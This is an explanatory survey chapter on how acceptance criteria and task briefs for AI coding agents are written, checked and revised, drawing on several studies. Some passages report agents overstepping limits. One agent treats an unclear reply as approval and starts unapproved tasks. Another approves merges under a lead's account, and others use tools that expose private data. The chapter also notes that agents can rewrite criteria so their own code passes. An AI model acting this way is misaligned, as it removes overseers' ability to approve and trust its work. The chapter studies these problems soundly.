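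CraftBench-UE sets three criteria for the outcome that a task requests. The outcome must be specific enough to verify with explicit checks, observable in a clean project without looking at a solution, and possible to implement through files or assets that the task names in advance. In one task, for example, a gliding character must fall more slowly, use up power while gliding, and fall normally once the power runs out. The second criterion would rule out a test for a private helper function, because nobody could derive that function from the requested behaviour.

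This strictness excludes some legitimate work. The benchmark has no creative tasks whose success depends on how something looks. A team that applied the same criteria to every request would have to reject one for a more attractive newsletter, or send it to a person instead of an automated verifier.

Koch focuses on the transition from discussion to implementation. Talking with an agent is a good way to discover requirements, but a long chat contains abandoned assumptions, and a reviewer can't easily tell which instruction led to a change. If the office manager writes "keep the last row" and corrects herself twenty messages later, an agent that works from the whole chat receives both instructions. Koch therefore wants a reviewed brief before implementation whenever a task affects things such as security, stored data or what customers see.

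The software version of Koch's brief covers scope, acceptance criteria, the existing design, constraints, build and test commands, required evidence and risk. It is stronger than Spec Kit's template on permissions and on how to check the work. It has no separate section for points deliberately left open, so a team would have to add one.

### The mailing-list ticket as a brief

"Remove duplicate entries from the mailing list" fails the first step of the gate, since it contains nothing that would fill most of the fields. Suppose the office manager then supplies a draft with two rules: keep the entry with the latest sign-up date, and keep the "unsubscribed" entry if there is one. The third step reveals a conflict. If Cy has an old entry marked "unsubscribed" and a newer one marked "subscribed", the two rules call for different entries. The office manager decides that an opt-out always wins,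 and the brief becomes:

In an example contract for cleaning a newsletter list, the goal is that no reader receives the newsletter twice and nobody who has opted out receives it. The function `clean_list(rows)` in `cleanup.py` takes a list of rows with the fields `address`, `name`, `signed_up` and `status`, and returns a new list. Ignoring capital letters, no two rows in the result may have the same address unless it is blank (C1), and every address on the old list must be on the new one (C2). For each address, the result must contain the row with the latest sign-up date, chosen only from the rows marked "unsubscribed" if there are any (C3). Every row in the result must be an unaltered row from the old list (C4). Each row with a blank address is kept once, and an empty list stays empty. The contract forbids changing the old file, installing packages or sending e-mail. It assumes that every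 row has a sign-up date, and it counts a reader with two addresses as two readers. It deliberately leaves open the order of the result and which row to keep if two candidates have the same date. The checks are one worked example, random lists for C1, C2 and C4, a shuffled list for C3, and a comparison of the old file before and after.

C3 refers to dates instead of the position in the file, which avoids the office manager's earlier mistake about the last row. The first assumption is a fact about the file that a script can check in seconds. The second is an admission that the program won't fully achieve the goal if a reader has two addresses.

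The worked example contains seven rows:

| Row | Address | Signed up | Status | In the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann@example.org | 2 May 2026 | Subscribed | Yes |
| 2 | cy@example.org | 1 April 2026 | Subscribed | No |
| 3 | bob@example.org | 10 March 2026 | Subscribed | Yes |
| 4 | Cy@example.org | 1 February 2025 | Unsubscribed | Yes |
| 5 | ann@example.org | 15 January 2024 | Subscribed | No |
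| 6 | Blank | 20 November 2023 | Subscribed | Yes |
| 7 | Blank | 5 June 2023 | Subscribed | Yes |

The test ignores the order of the result, since the brief leaves it open. It gives these verdicts on six programs:

| Program | Rows it returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drops every repeated address | 3, 6, 7 | Fails |
| Treats capital and small letters as different | 1 to 7 | Fails |
| Keeps the last row in the file | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails |
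| Ignores opt-outs | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Fails |
| Follows the brief and sorts by address | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | Passes |
| Keeps the first row in the file, unless one is unsubscribed | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | Passes |

The last program is wrong because it ignores the dates. It passes only because the example happens to list the newest rows first. The shuffled list exposes the error. Row order shouldn't matter, so a correct program must keep the same rows after the shuffle, provided that no two candidates have the same date. If row 5 moves ahead of row 1, the faulty program keeps row 5 instead.

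Before the agent starts, the team can also check whether the tests reject code that does none of the required work. Running them on the existing code doesn't show this, because `clean_list` doesn't exist yet and every test that calls it fails. InfraDev instead uses a hollow patch, which defines the new names without implementing them. A hollow `clean_list` that returned its input unchanged would fail the worked example but pass the shuffle test and the check for C2, so those two checks are useful only in combination with others.

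### Complete briefs with wrong entries

Suppose Cy opted out in 2025, missed the newsletter, and signed up again in April 2026. The program keeps row 4, as the brief requires, and Cy stops receiving the newsletter. The file records when people signed up but not when they opted out, so the program can't tell whether Cy opted out before or after April. Every field of the brief has content, every criterion is testable, no two criteria conflict, and all the tests pass, yet the office manager chose the wrong rule for people who come back. Her statement of the goal doesn't expose the mistake either, because it depends on the same idea of what an opt-out means.

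The fourth step of the gate can also miss an open point. For example, the brief doesn't specify whether "ann@example.org" with a trailing space is the same address as the one without. A program could keep both and pass every listed test, and Ann would get two newsletters. Nobody left this point open on purpose, and a check for empty fields wouldn't find it, because the edge-case field isn't empty.

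Benchmark developers have run into the same problem. SWE-Bench Pro includes written requirements and interface names, but OpenAI's audit found that these didn't always match the tests.

A strict gate may even encourage bad entries. A requester in a hurry can write "None" under edge cases to get past the first step. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity, concedes that no guide can overcome "the careless or indifferent writer". A coding model can also fill in the whole form from the original one-line ticket, and the result would probably look more thorough than the office manager's own attempt. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* makes the user responsible for finding omissions in model-drafted specifications, but a user who skims a page of plausible rules may approve several she never wanted.

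The gate is itself a verifier, so it can't distinguish the office manager's decisions from a model's guesses unless they are labeled in the text. A simple improvement is to record who supplied each entry next to it, so the office manager knows which lines to read most carefully.

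## Finding missing criteria through questions and examples

Gaps in acceptance criteria are easy to miss because readers notice one only when they can think of more than one way the code could behave. For example, an office manager's ticket for a mailing list might not say how to handle an address with a trailing space. She knows what she wants, so the ticket looks complete to her. A coding model that settles on its usual interpretation has the same problem, because the ticket is consistent with that interpretation too.

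Any program written from a ticket has to fill in whatever the ticket leaves open. So if a model writes several programs from one ticket and they return different results for the same input list, either one of them has a bug or the ticket allows more than one result. The user can decide which by looking at the results, without reading any code.

### One round on the mailing-list ticket

Suppose an AI assistant writes five programs and three possible tests from the ticket "Remove duplicate entries from the mailing list". It then runs every test on every program.

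| Program | Test 1: two copies of ann@example.org become one | Test 2: Ann@example.org and ann@example.org both stay | Test 3: bob@example.org stays ahead of ann@example.org |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Keeps the first copy, ignores capitals | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Keeps the latest copy, ignores capitals | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Drops every repeated address | Fail | Pass | Pass |
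| Keeps the first copy, sorts the list | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Score | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

A test's score is the number of programs in the smaller group, passing or failing, divided by the number in the larger one. A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whatever the answer is, while a test that every program passes scores 0 and isn't worth asking about.

The assistant therefore starts with test 2 and asks whether both spellings should stay. The office manager says no, so the assistant discards the three programs that keep both. Her answer also becomes a test for later versions of the program, whose result for this list must not contain both spellings. If she instead types in the right result, say Ann@example.org alone, the test is more exact and also rules out the program that keeps the latest copy. That test would be too strict if she doesn't care which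 spelling is kept.

This round does not settle the most important open point, which is whether to keep one copy of a repeated address or drop them all. The program that drops every repeated address is eliminated only because it treats capital and small letters as different. Both remaining programs pass test 1, so its score falls to 0 and the assistant never asks about it. This does not harm the charity, but the prize-draw organiser would also say no to test 2 and be left with two programs that keep one copy. If the assistant had asked for the right result, the organiser would have answered with an empty list. None of the five programs returns that, so the answer would have revealed the misreading.

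The method also finds nothing if all the programs interpret the instruction the same way. In Councilman and colleagues' study, all six models copied the file from the controller, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the instruction's two other possible meanings.

### TiCoder and its user study

The scoring rule and both ways of answering come from TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues presented in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Earlier tools for generating programs from examples also searched for inputs on which two programs behave differently, but they used symbolic methods that don't carry over to general-purpose languages such as Python. TiCoder has a language model write the tests and then runs them. The user can answer yes, no, or that a test makes no sense, for example because it asks for the square root of a negative number. This third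 answer removes no programs.

In the user study, 15 people each did three small Python tasks, using a different assistant for each one. Each task came with five suggested programs, four of them with bugs, and participants had to find the correct one. The first assistant only showed all five programs. The second also asked whether each of two tests should pass, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked for the outputs.

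| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Cognitive load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Asks whether a test should pass | 84% | 28 |
| Asks for the output | 64% | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Answering the questions didn't make the tasks take longer overall.

A correct answer from the participant removed only one or two of the five programs, which would have raised the chance of success by random guessing from 20% to at most 33%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the tests drawing participants' attention to cases they would not otherwise have tried. Nine of the 15 participants worked in academia, although Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers.

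A wrong answer does more damage than no answer because it removes the correct program, so the participant can only pick a faulty one or conclude that none is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider an option to skip a question essential. Participants in the study worked from someone else's task description, so the results don't show how reliably people answer questions about what they want themselves.

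A larger experiment replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of tasks where the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points, averaged over four models and two sets of Python exercises. This gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a busy office manager would achieve.

Lahiri has since placed TiCoder at the low-effort end of a range of formal specifications, which extends to languages complete enough for a tool to derive correct code from them. The tests target points where different models would write different code, and a team can add stronger specifications if it needs them. Other researchers have let agents ask questions in their own words. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several 2026 benchmarks in which an agent can question a simulated user about programming exercises, repository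 issues or whole projects.

### How seldom agents ask

An agent that can ask questions in its own words must first notice that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 48 tasks, including spreadsheet reports, meeting schedules and software repairs. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are ambiguous or missing.

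Five models each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and followed all the constraints in the complete version, including any it had not seen.

| Version | Finished | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
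|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing, but still in fewer than a third of runs. They asked far less often when the goal was ambiguous, presumably because one reading of it can look like a complete instruction. A missing constraint is even harder to notice, because the request makes sense without it and the agent can finish the job.

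The 0% in the last row needs careful interpretation because the missing-constraint versions did more than omit a constraint. In the scheduling task, the complete version prohibits two tools that expose private data, and the tools' descriptions warn against using them. The other version drops the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. A conscientious person might well have opened the same files. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents are careless, but good evidence that finishing a task doesn't show whether an agent followed unstated rules.

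Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete version. This assumes that one question would recover all the missing information. Even so, the estimated success rate with missing constraints is only 3.2%. The few runs that contained questions would have succeeded about 65% of the time, but they account for only 4.2% of the failures that complete information could have prevented.

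Whether an agent asks questions depends heavily on its harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of the incomplete runs with the NullClaw harness and in 3.0% with OpenClaw. Some harness settings may have discouraged questions. Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode. A team that wants its agent to ask questions should therefore test the combination of model and harness it uses.

Each question takes up somebody's time, so asking more isn't always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) focuses on the quality of questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on the user.

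### What the answers are worth

Li and colleagues' benchmark lets agents ask for missing requirements and get answers. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a language model that has the complete requirements. The agent must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

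| Model | Tasks passed without questions | With questions | With complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two thirds of the gap. Some of that gain probably comes from details that the tests rely on and nobody could guess, such as how to start the program and what format its output should have. Among nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67%), though it had also helped construct them.

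These conditions favoured asking questions. Agents had instructions to clarify critical details, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The simulated client was also always available, while an office manager may be slower to reply or may not know the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and a separate instance of the same model checked each reply for accuracy. In the table's row for GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent was therefore questioning another copy of itself.

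Even after the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the request, the models described it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. When a model described a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the description was wrong. Having an agent explain what it is about to build is therefore worthwhile, although a correct explanation doesn't ensure correct code.

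Asking everything at the start has limits. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The remaining 31% came up later, and some of those may have been preferences that clients discovered only when they saw the work.

### Questions from a specification-first verifier

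A verifier can also look for open questions while it writes tests. In Sion and April's experiment with three Python services, the verifiers that worked from the specification before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. This high rate is little evidence of the questions' quality, and when nearly every run produces a question, its presence is only weak evidence that something important is missing.

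The documents service is a better test, because Sion and April deliberately left five points open in its specification. They report that the verifiers raised two of these, and not in every run: how to ignore case for letters outside the basic English alphabet, and whether an empty idempotency key (the identifier that prevents duplicate payments) is valid.

| Verifier | Letters outside the English alphabet | Empty key |
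|---|---|---|
| Same model as the builder, specification only | 4 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| Same model, specification first, then code | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Same model, specification and code together | Never | Never |
| Other provider's model, specification first, then code | Never | Never |

Seeing the code from the start may have hidden the open points, since the code already contains an answer to each. But the other provider's verifier also began with the specification and missed both points, so the order of reading can't be the whole explanation. No verifier's list of questions included whether an administrator may read every document, the open question in Sion and April's sample contract. These counts are only suggestive because they come from five runs on one service, but they do show that an empty list of questions is poor evidence that a specification is complete.

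### Criteria drafted by models and approved by people

A model can also draft the criteria for a person to correct, instead of asking questions. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which up to four language models write acceptance criteria for the same user story. The prototype displays the criteria side by side, and a reviewer selects criteria, edits them or requests new ones. The criteria become final only when the reviewer submits them.

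Differences between the drafts can reveal undecided questions, much as differences between programs do. If one draft for the mailing list keeps the earliest entry and another keeps the latest, the office manager can see that she needs to choose. Abbasi and colleagues regard such differences as a sign that a person should look more closely. However, differences are harder to spot in prose than in program outputs, and drafts that make the same default choice won't differ on that point.

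Correcting a model's draft takes less effort than starting from an empty form, and the draft may include cases that the office manager would have forgotten. But she may approve a fluent list without reading it properly, as she might with a brief that a model has filled in.

The prototype doesn't yet provide evidence on which effect is larger. Abbasi and colleagues don't claim that it makes criteria more accurate, and they point out that a final submission records a decision without showing that the criteria are correct. In their banking example, the submitted version contains similar criteria from two models about updating the account balance. The repetition is harmless, but it shows that unnecessary text can get through a review.

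The TiCoder study offers some indirect evidence about whether people notice when a proposed result is wrong. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed result 0 for the list [1,2,4,6] correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the result themselves, half wrongly answered 3. Some of those who accepted 0 might therefore also have accepted 3, as Fakhoury and colleagues also suggest. In another task, though, both proposed results were wrong, and all the participants who saw them rejected them. Only a few people saw each version, and they were judging two short examples, so the findings may not apply to someone reviewing many criteria in a row.

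Abbasi and colleagues' prototype logs selections, edits and submission times, which could help show how carefully people review. A team could also measure this directly by adding a criterion it knows is wrong, such as "Delete every reader who signed up twice", and counting how often reviewers remove it.

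## Effects and costs of stricter task specifications

Questions, drafts and gates all take people's time, which is worthwhile only if the resulting task descriptions lead to better software or cheaper work. The best test is to give an agent the same task with different descriptions and compare the results, but few researchers have done this. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of issues or projects that also differ in other ways, or from developers' accounts of their own work.

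### Removing parts of a specification

Smékal ran an experiment of this kind with Spec Kit's template. A language model drafted full specifications for five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Smékal edited them by hand and then removed one or more sections at a time. The model Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. For comparison, the experiment also included one prompt that contained only the output of the failing tests and one that revealed the solution, which brought the total to 2,700 runs.

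The table shows the average effect of each cut, with 90% credible intervals in brackets. A turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result.

| Removed | Cost | Turns | Solve rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the header and user story | +29.7% (5.1 to 58.7) | +16.4% (4.9 to 30.7) | −1.9 (−7.4 to 3.6) |
| Acceptance scenarios | +11.6% (−5.3 to 32.3) | +7.0% (1.6 to 14.1) | −0.2 (−5.6 to 5.1) |
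| Functional requirements | −2.4% (−11.8 to 5.8) | −0.6% (−5.3 to 3.9) | −0.1 (−5.5 to 5.2) |
| Edge cases | −2.6% (−9.5 to 4.3) | −1.4% (−5.8 to 3.3) | +0.5 (−4.8 to 5.8) |
| Success criteria | −5.4% (−12.7 to 2.4) | −1.6% (−5.6 to 2.4) | −0.6 (−6.0 to 4.8) |

The acceptance scenarios (Given/When/Then cases) and the success criteria (prose) state much the same requirements, but the agent worked longer only when the scenarios were removed. Smékal concludes that concreteness is what helps. The results for raw test output support this, since it was the cheapest realistic prompt on four of the five tasks at low effort. In at least one task, the scenarios also included a few lines of Python that the agent could run, which may explain part of their benefit.

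The effect of removing detail from the specification depended on the task and on how much the model reasoned. Cutting the specification to a user story raised the cost by 13% on one task and 115% on another. Removing the scenarios increased the number of turns by 20.1% at the lowest reasoning effort but only 2.1% at the highest, presumably because a model that reasons at length works out the missing details itself.

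No cut had a clear effect on the solve rate, but the model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so better descriptions could hardly have helped. Even the shortest specifications were fairly precise. One user story requires an operation to preserve a coordinate's data type and describes a test for this. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving out details that an agent can recover, and provides little evidence about points that only the requester can decide. Li and colleagues' freelance tasks, where complete requirements raised one model's pass rate from 6% to 75%, are better evidence on those points.

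The savings were also small in money. A run cost about 12 cents on average at the lowest effort and 56 cents at the highest, so a 30% increase is at most about 17 cents, or ten seconds of pay at $60 an hour. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from only one model and five tasks. Based on the 95% intervals, neither the 29.7% increase in cost nor the 7.0% increase in turns is clearly different from zero.

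*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites another controlled comparison, a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of scenarios. When the end of the prompt spelled out the agent's permissions and limits, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never acted outside the request. When Qu and colleagues removed only that passage, the agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. This is direct evidence for stating permissions in an input contract, though for a single model. Agents still break many stated constraints. On the ANCHOR benchmark, which the paper also cites, the best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, and only 19.0% of tasks passed every item.

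### Issues that led to merged code

Sayagh studied 3,180 real pull requests by GitHub's Copilot and the issues they addressed, rather than benchmark tasks. For each of the 32 quality criteria, Sayagh compared merge rates between issues that GPT-5-mini had scored 4 or 5 and those it had scored 0 to 3.

| Quality of the issue | Difference in merge rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Contains everything needed to act on it | +16.7 |
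| Small enough for one change | +16.4 |
| Familiar kind of task | +13.1 |
| Covers normal and exceptional behaviour | +10.7 |
| Avoids ambiguity | +8.4 |
| Breaks the work into steps | +7.6 |
| Suggests how to approach the solution | +6.1 |
| Names external services it depends on | −6.9 |
| Gives configuration and version details | −9.4 |
| Gives steps to reproduce the problem | −11.5 |

Maintainers merged 77.1% of the pull requests from the 118 issues that scored high on every criterion positively associated with merging, compared with 45.9% for the 292 issues that scored low on all of them. Shorter descriptions and shorter discussions were also associated with higher merge rates.

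Acceptance criteria were much weaker predictors of merging. Two of the 32 criteria concern them directly: whether the issue describes how to verify the change, and whether the conditions for success match the work requested. Sayagh trained models to predict merging from these two alone. Given one merged and one closed pull request, such a model would pick the merged one 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used only general features, such as issue length and the number of earlier pull requests in the project, reached 61% to 69%, and the best model with all the features reached 72%.

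Sayagh also ranked the features by importance, but first dropped those that overlapped strongly with others, including both acceptance criteria. The ranking therefore can't show whether these criteria have an effect of their own. The result for normal and exceptional behaviour is more encouraging, and GitHub's advice includes such cases in the acceptance criteria.

These differences don't show that rewriting an issue would help. Scope depends mostly on the task, so a request to rename a file is small and familiar however badly it is worded. Reproduction steps may be associated with lower merge rates because they appear in reports of difficult bugs. Smékal cites a study by Khatib and colleagues in which agents were instead more likely to solve SWE-bench Verified issues that included reproduction scripts. That study covered a narrower range of tasks and used tests to judge the patches, either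 of which could explain the disagreement.

Merging is also a poor measure of correctness, because a maintainer can merge faulty code or close a correct pull request when the feature isn't a priority. Clear acceptance criteria might lower the merge rate by giving reviewers better grounds for rejecting bad code, in which case the weak association would hide a benefit.

### Specification quality and bug fixes

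Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, studied what happens after code is merged. They scored the specifications, plans and task lists in 114 open-source repositories from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities. Seven of these, including "unambiguous", "complete" and "verifiable", come from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 standard. The researchers then divided the repositories into three bands by total score and compared the bands' medians.

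| Measure | Bottom band (18 or less) | Middle band (19–22) | Top band (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Code complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

The bug and vulnerability figures are counts of issues that SonarQube, a static analysis tool, flagged in the code, so they don't measure how often the software failed for users. The difference in bugs between the top and bottom bands was not statistically significant.

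The middle band is almost identical to the bottom one on bug fixes and complexity. Either specifications help only when they are very good, or the top repositories differ in some other way. The top repositories have more contributors, and Claudino and colleagues acknowledge that larger projects may invest more in their specifications. The analysis doesn't control for size, age or programming language.

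The correlations across all the repositories are also weak. The correlation between the total score and the share of bug-fixing commits is −0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in rank. The share depends on how a team words its commit messages, because the researchers counted messages that begin with terms such as "fix". A project that adds many features will also have a smaller share of fixes, even if it has just as many bugs. The total score combines ten qualities, so it can't isolate the contribution of testable criteria. Every repository in the sample used specifications, so there is no comparison with projects that had none. Claudino and colleagues present the associations as hypotheses for further study.

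They also asked 15 practitioners to rate 40 practices for writing specifications. Twelve agreed that requirements should have measurable outcomes, and 13 wanted explicit conditions for when the work is complete. One said that an agent's report that 780 tests have passed doesn't show what the tests cover. Another's team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Practitioners in Femmer and colleagues' study saw little risk in "should", but their readers were coworkers who shared the convention for using it.

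Some of the 15 thought certain practices weren't worth the effort. One saw little use for detailed delivery planning early in a project, when the aim is just to get the program running. Another doubted that anyone would read all the documents agents produce.

### More planning and more review

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who had built specification tools. They also analysed discussions on Reddit and the specifications in 266 active repositories. Most practitioners found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, with less rework and supervision. But they couldn't separate this effect from the improvement in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that after months of use it couldn't prove the method had improved its code.

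The same team found that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens as prompting the agent directly. By contrast, Smékal found that fuller specifications save tokens, but the agents in that study received finished specifications, and the figures leave out the work of drafting them. In practice, an agent often drafts the specification and revises it several times. One practitioner complained that 80% of the tokens went into making a plan.

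Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from the developer having to decide what they want before handing over the work. They propose testing this with three groups of agents: one that receives a specification, one whose developer writes a specification but withholds it, and one with no specification. If they are right, a specification that a model writes and nobody reads closely would lose much of its value.

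Such briefs seem to be common. Most practitioners who used other people's tools or their own informal workflows read specifications only partly or left the review to other agents. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, so these figures are only weak evidence of how carefully anyone read them.

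Abdo and Brom examine the burden of a gate in more detail. They designed a workflow in which the user must approve the specification, the plan and the task list before the next stage starts. A reviewer agent first checks each document against a fixed list of defects. They analysed the logs of nine features in seven of their own projects.

First reviews reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications and all four task lists. The listed defects cited most often were technical claims without proof (15 of 90 citations), subjective acceptance criteria (11), and task checks that couldn't run as written (9).

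Nobody checked whether these findings were real defects. The reviewer reported at least one defect in 106 of 111 calls, although its instructions said to expect none most of the time. An AI reviewer that almost always finds something is poorly suited to deciding which documents pass, because its objections don't separate good documents from bad ones.

The reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens, or nearly 600,000 per document. In the three projects for which partial main transcripts survive, the reviewer spent about half of its recorded tokens rechecking documents after a report with no blocking defects. Six of those 30 repeat reviews reported new blocking defects, but the documents had changed in the meantime, so the earlier reviews had not necessarily missed anything.

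Nearly all the controls in this workflow were instructions to the model they were meant to restrain. In one project, the agent in charge asked the users whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. It took their unclear reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the tasks. The agent edited them and started them within two minutes without asking.

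A program that refuses to start unapproved work would have prevented this, but it would also have to establish who gave the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a start-up that began requiring someone other than the author to review each change. In 71 of the 263 merges that followed, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

Their study shows how a gate can fail, but not whether a gate improves the work, because it included no comparison with work done without one. The designers were also the only users, and five of the nine features produced books, a dossier or a paper instead of software.

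### Specifications that go out of date

A specification also requires work after the task is finished. Agarwal and colleagues describe a specification that requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60 minutes, it has departed from the specification. If the team later decides that 60 is right and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. In both cases a check can detect the mismatch between the code and the specification, but a person has to decide which is wrong.

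An outdated specification can do more harm than none. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI in which the instruction file no longer matched the code. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. A test based on an old criterion would do further harm by rejecting the code that the team now wants.

Implementation detail also makes specifications harder to keep up to date. A language model judged that 77.6% of the specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' repositories contained such detail. Three quarters of those specifications named things such as classes, functions or library versions, which programmers often change without changing what the software does. The practitioners had reasons for including these details, for example when an agent couldn't know about an internal system.

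It is harder to tell how many specifications are out of date. In the sample, 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit, but this does not necessarily mean they are outdated. Many describe a single completed change and never needed an update, and moving a file hides its earlier history.

### Whether criteria can be complete before the code exists

There are two reasons to think that even a good contract can't settle everything in advance, which makes these drawbacks harder to justify.

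The first is that a sufficiently detailed specification is itself code. A text with no open points determines what the software does for every possible input, which is exactly what a program does. Its author has to make all the decisions a programmer would make, but in a language that a computer can't run and therefore can't test. The charity's brief for `clean_list` takes more than 200 words. A program that follows it is much shorter:

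```
def clean_list(rows):
    groups, result = {}, []
    for row in rows:
        key = row["address"].lower()
        if key:
            groups.setdefault(key, []).append(row)
        else:
            result.append(row)
    for group in groups.values():
        opted_out = [r for r in group if r["status"] == "unsubscribed"]
        result.append(max(opted_out or group, key=lambda r: r["signed_up"]))
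    return result
```

The program also handles cases that the brief doesn't specify. It puts blank addresses first, keeps the row nearer the top of the file if two candidates have the same date, and treats an address with a trailing space as different from the same address without one. A brief that covered all of this would repeat the whole program in English, so the charity would have paid for the same work twice.

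The second reason is that building software reveals requirements. "On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation" (William Swartout and Robert Balzer, 1982) argues that a team can't finish the specification before it starts to build. The available technology may force a change. For example, storing a stack in a fixed-size array limits how many items it can hold. An implementation may also suggest new features, as when a programmer builds a search command on an existing pattern-matching routine and users get wildcards that nobody had thought to request.

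The practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study similarly kept developing their idea of what they wanted as they built, and some made a prototype first when the idea was still vague. The office manager, too, may not think about readers who opt out and later return until she sees Cy's two entries in the real file.

A criterion can constrain the result without prescribing the method. Two lines are enough to specify the maximum of a list, and the theorem that decompression restores the original data is far shorter than a compression library. This works well when the method is long and the desired result is simple to state, but a short criterion may also accept useless programs, such as a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged. The approach helps less with `clean_list`, where most of the program consists of rules about which rows to keep, because those rules are requirements that the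 criterion has to include.

A second reply is that a team could specify only the points where a wrong guess would have serious consequences and let the agent decide the rest. Some practitioners already do this, and one tool builder said that the consequences of failure determine how rigorous a specification must be. However, most of the tool users who explained how they decide went by the size or complexity of the task, and a small task can still be risky. The charity's program is only twelve lines long, but a mistake in it could send newsletters to people who have opted out. A team also can't assess in advance the risk of a problem that comes to light only during the work.

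The third reply is that people can revise a contract. If the office manager learns about Cy, she can change the opt-out rule, and the team can update the tests and run the agent again. This is the best answer to Swartout and Balzer, who object only to completing the specification first. But every revision needs attention from people who already often read only part of the specification, and the team has to recheck code that passed under the old version.

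It also matters who revises the criteria, because an agent that can edit them after writing the code can turn its own choices into requirements, and its code will then pass. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, agents amended approved task lists during the work although no rule provided for it. The users approved those amendments, but in the case of the figures the agent had only assumed their consent. Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing people which lines of the acceptance criteria have changed so they can confirm or reject each change.

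Even a careful revision procedure starts only when someone notices a problem. Unless Cy complains about the missing newsletters, the office manager has no reason to reopen the contract.
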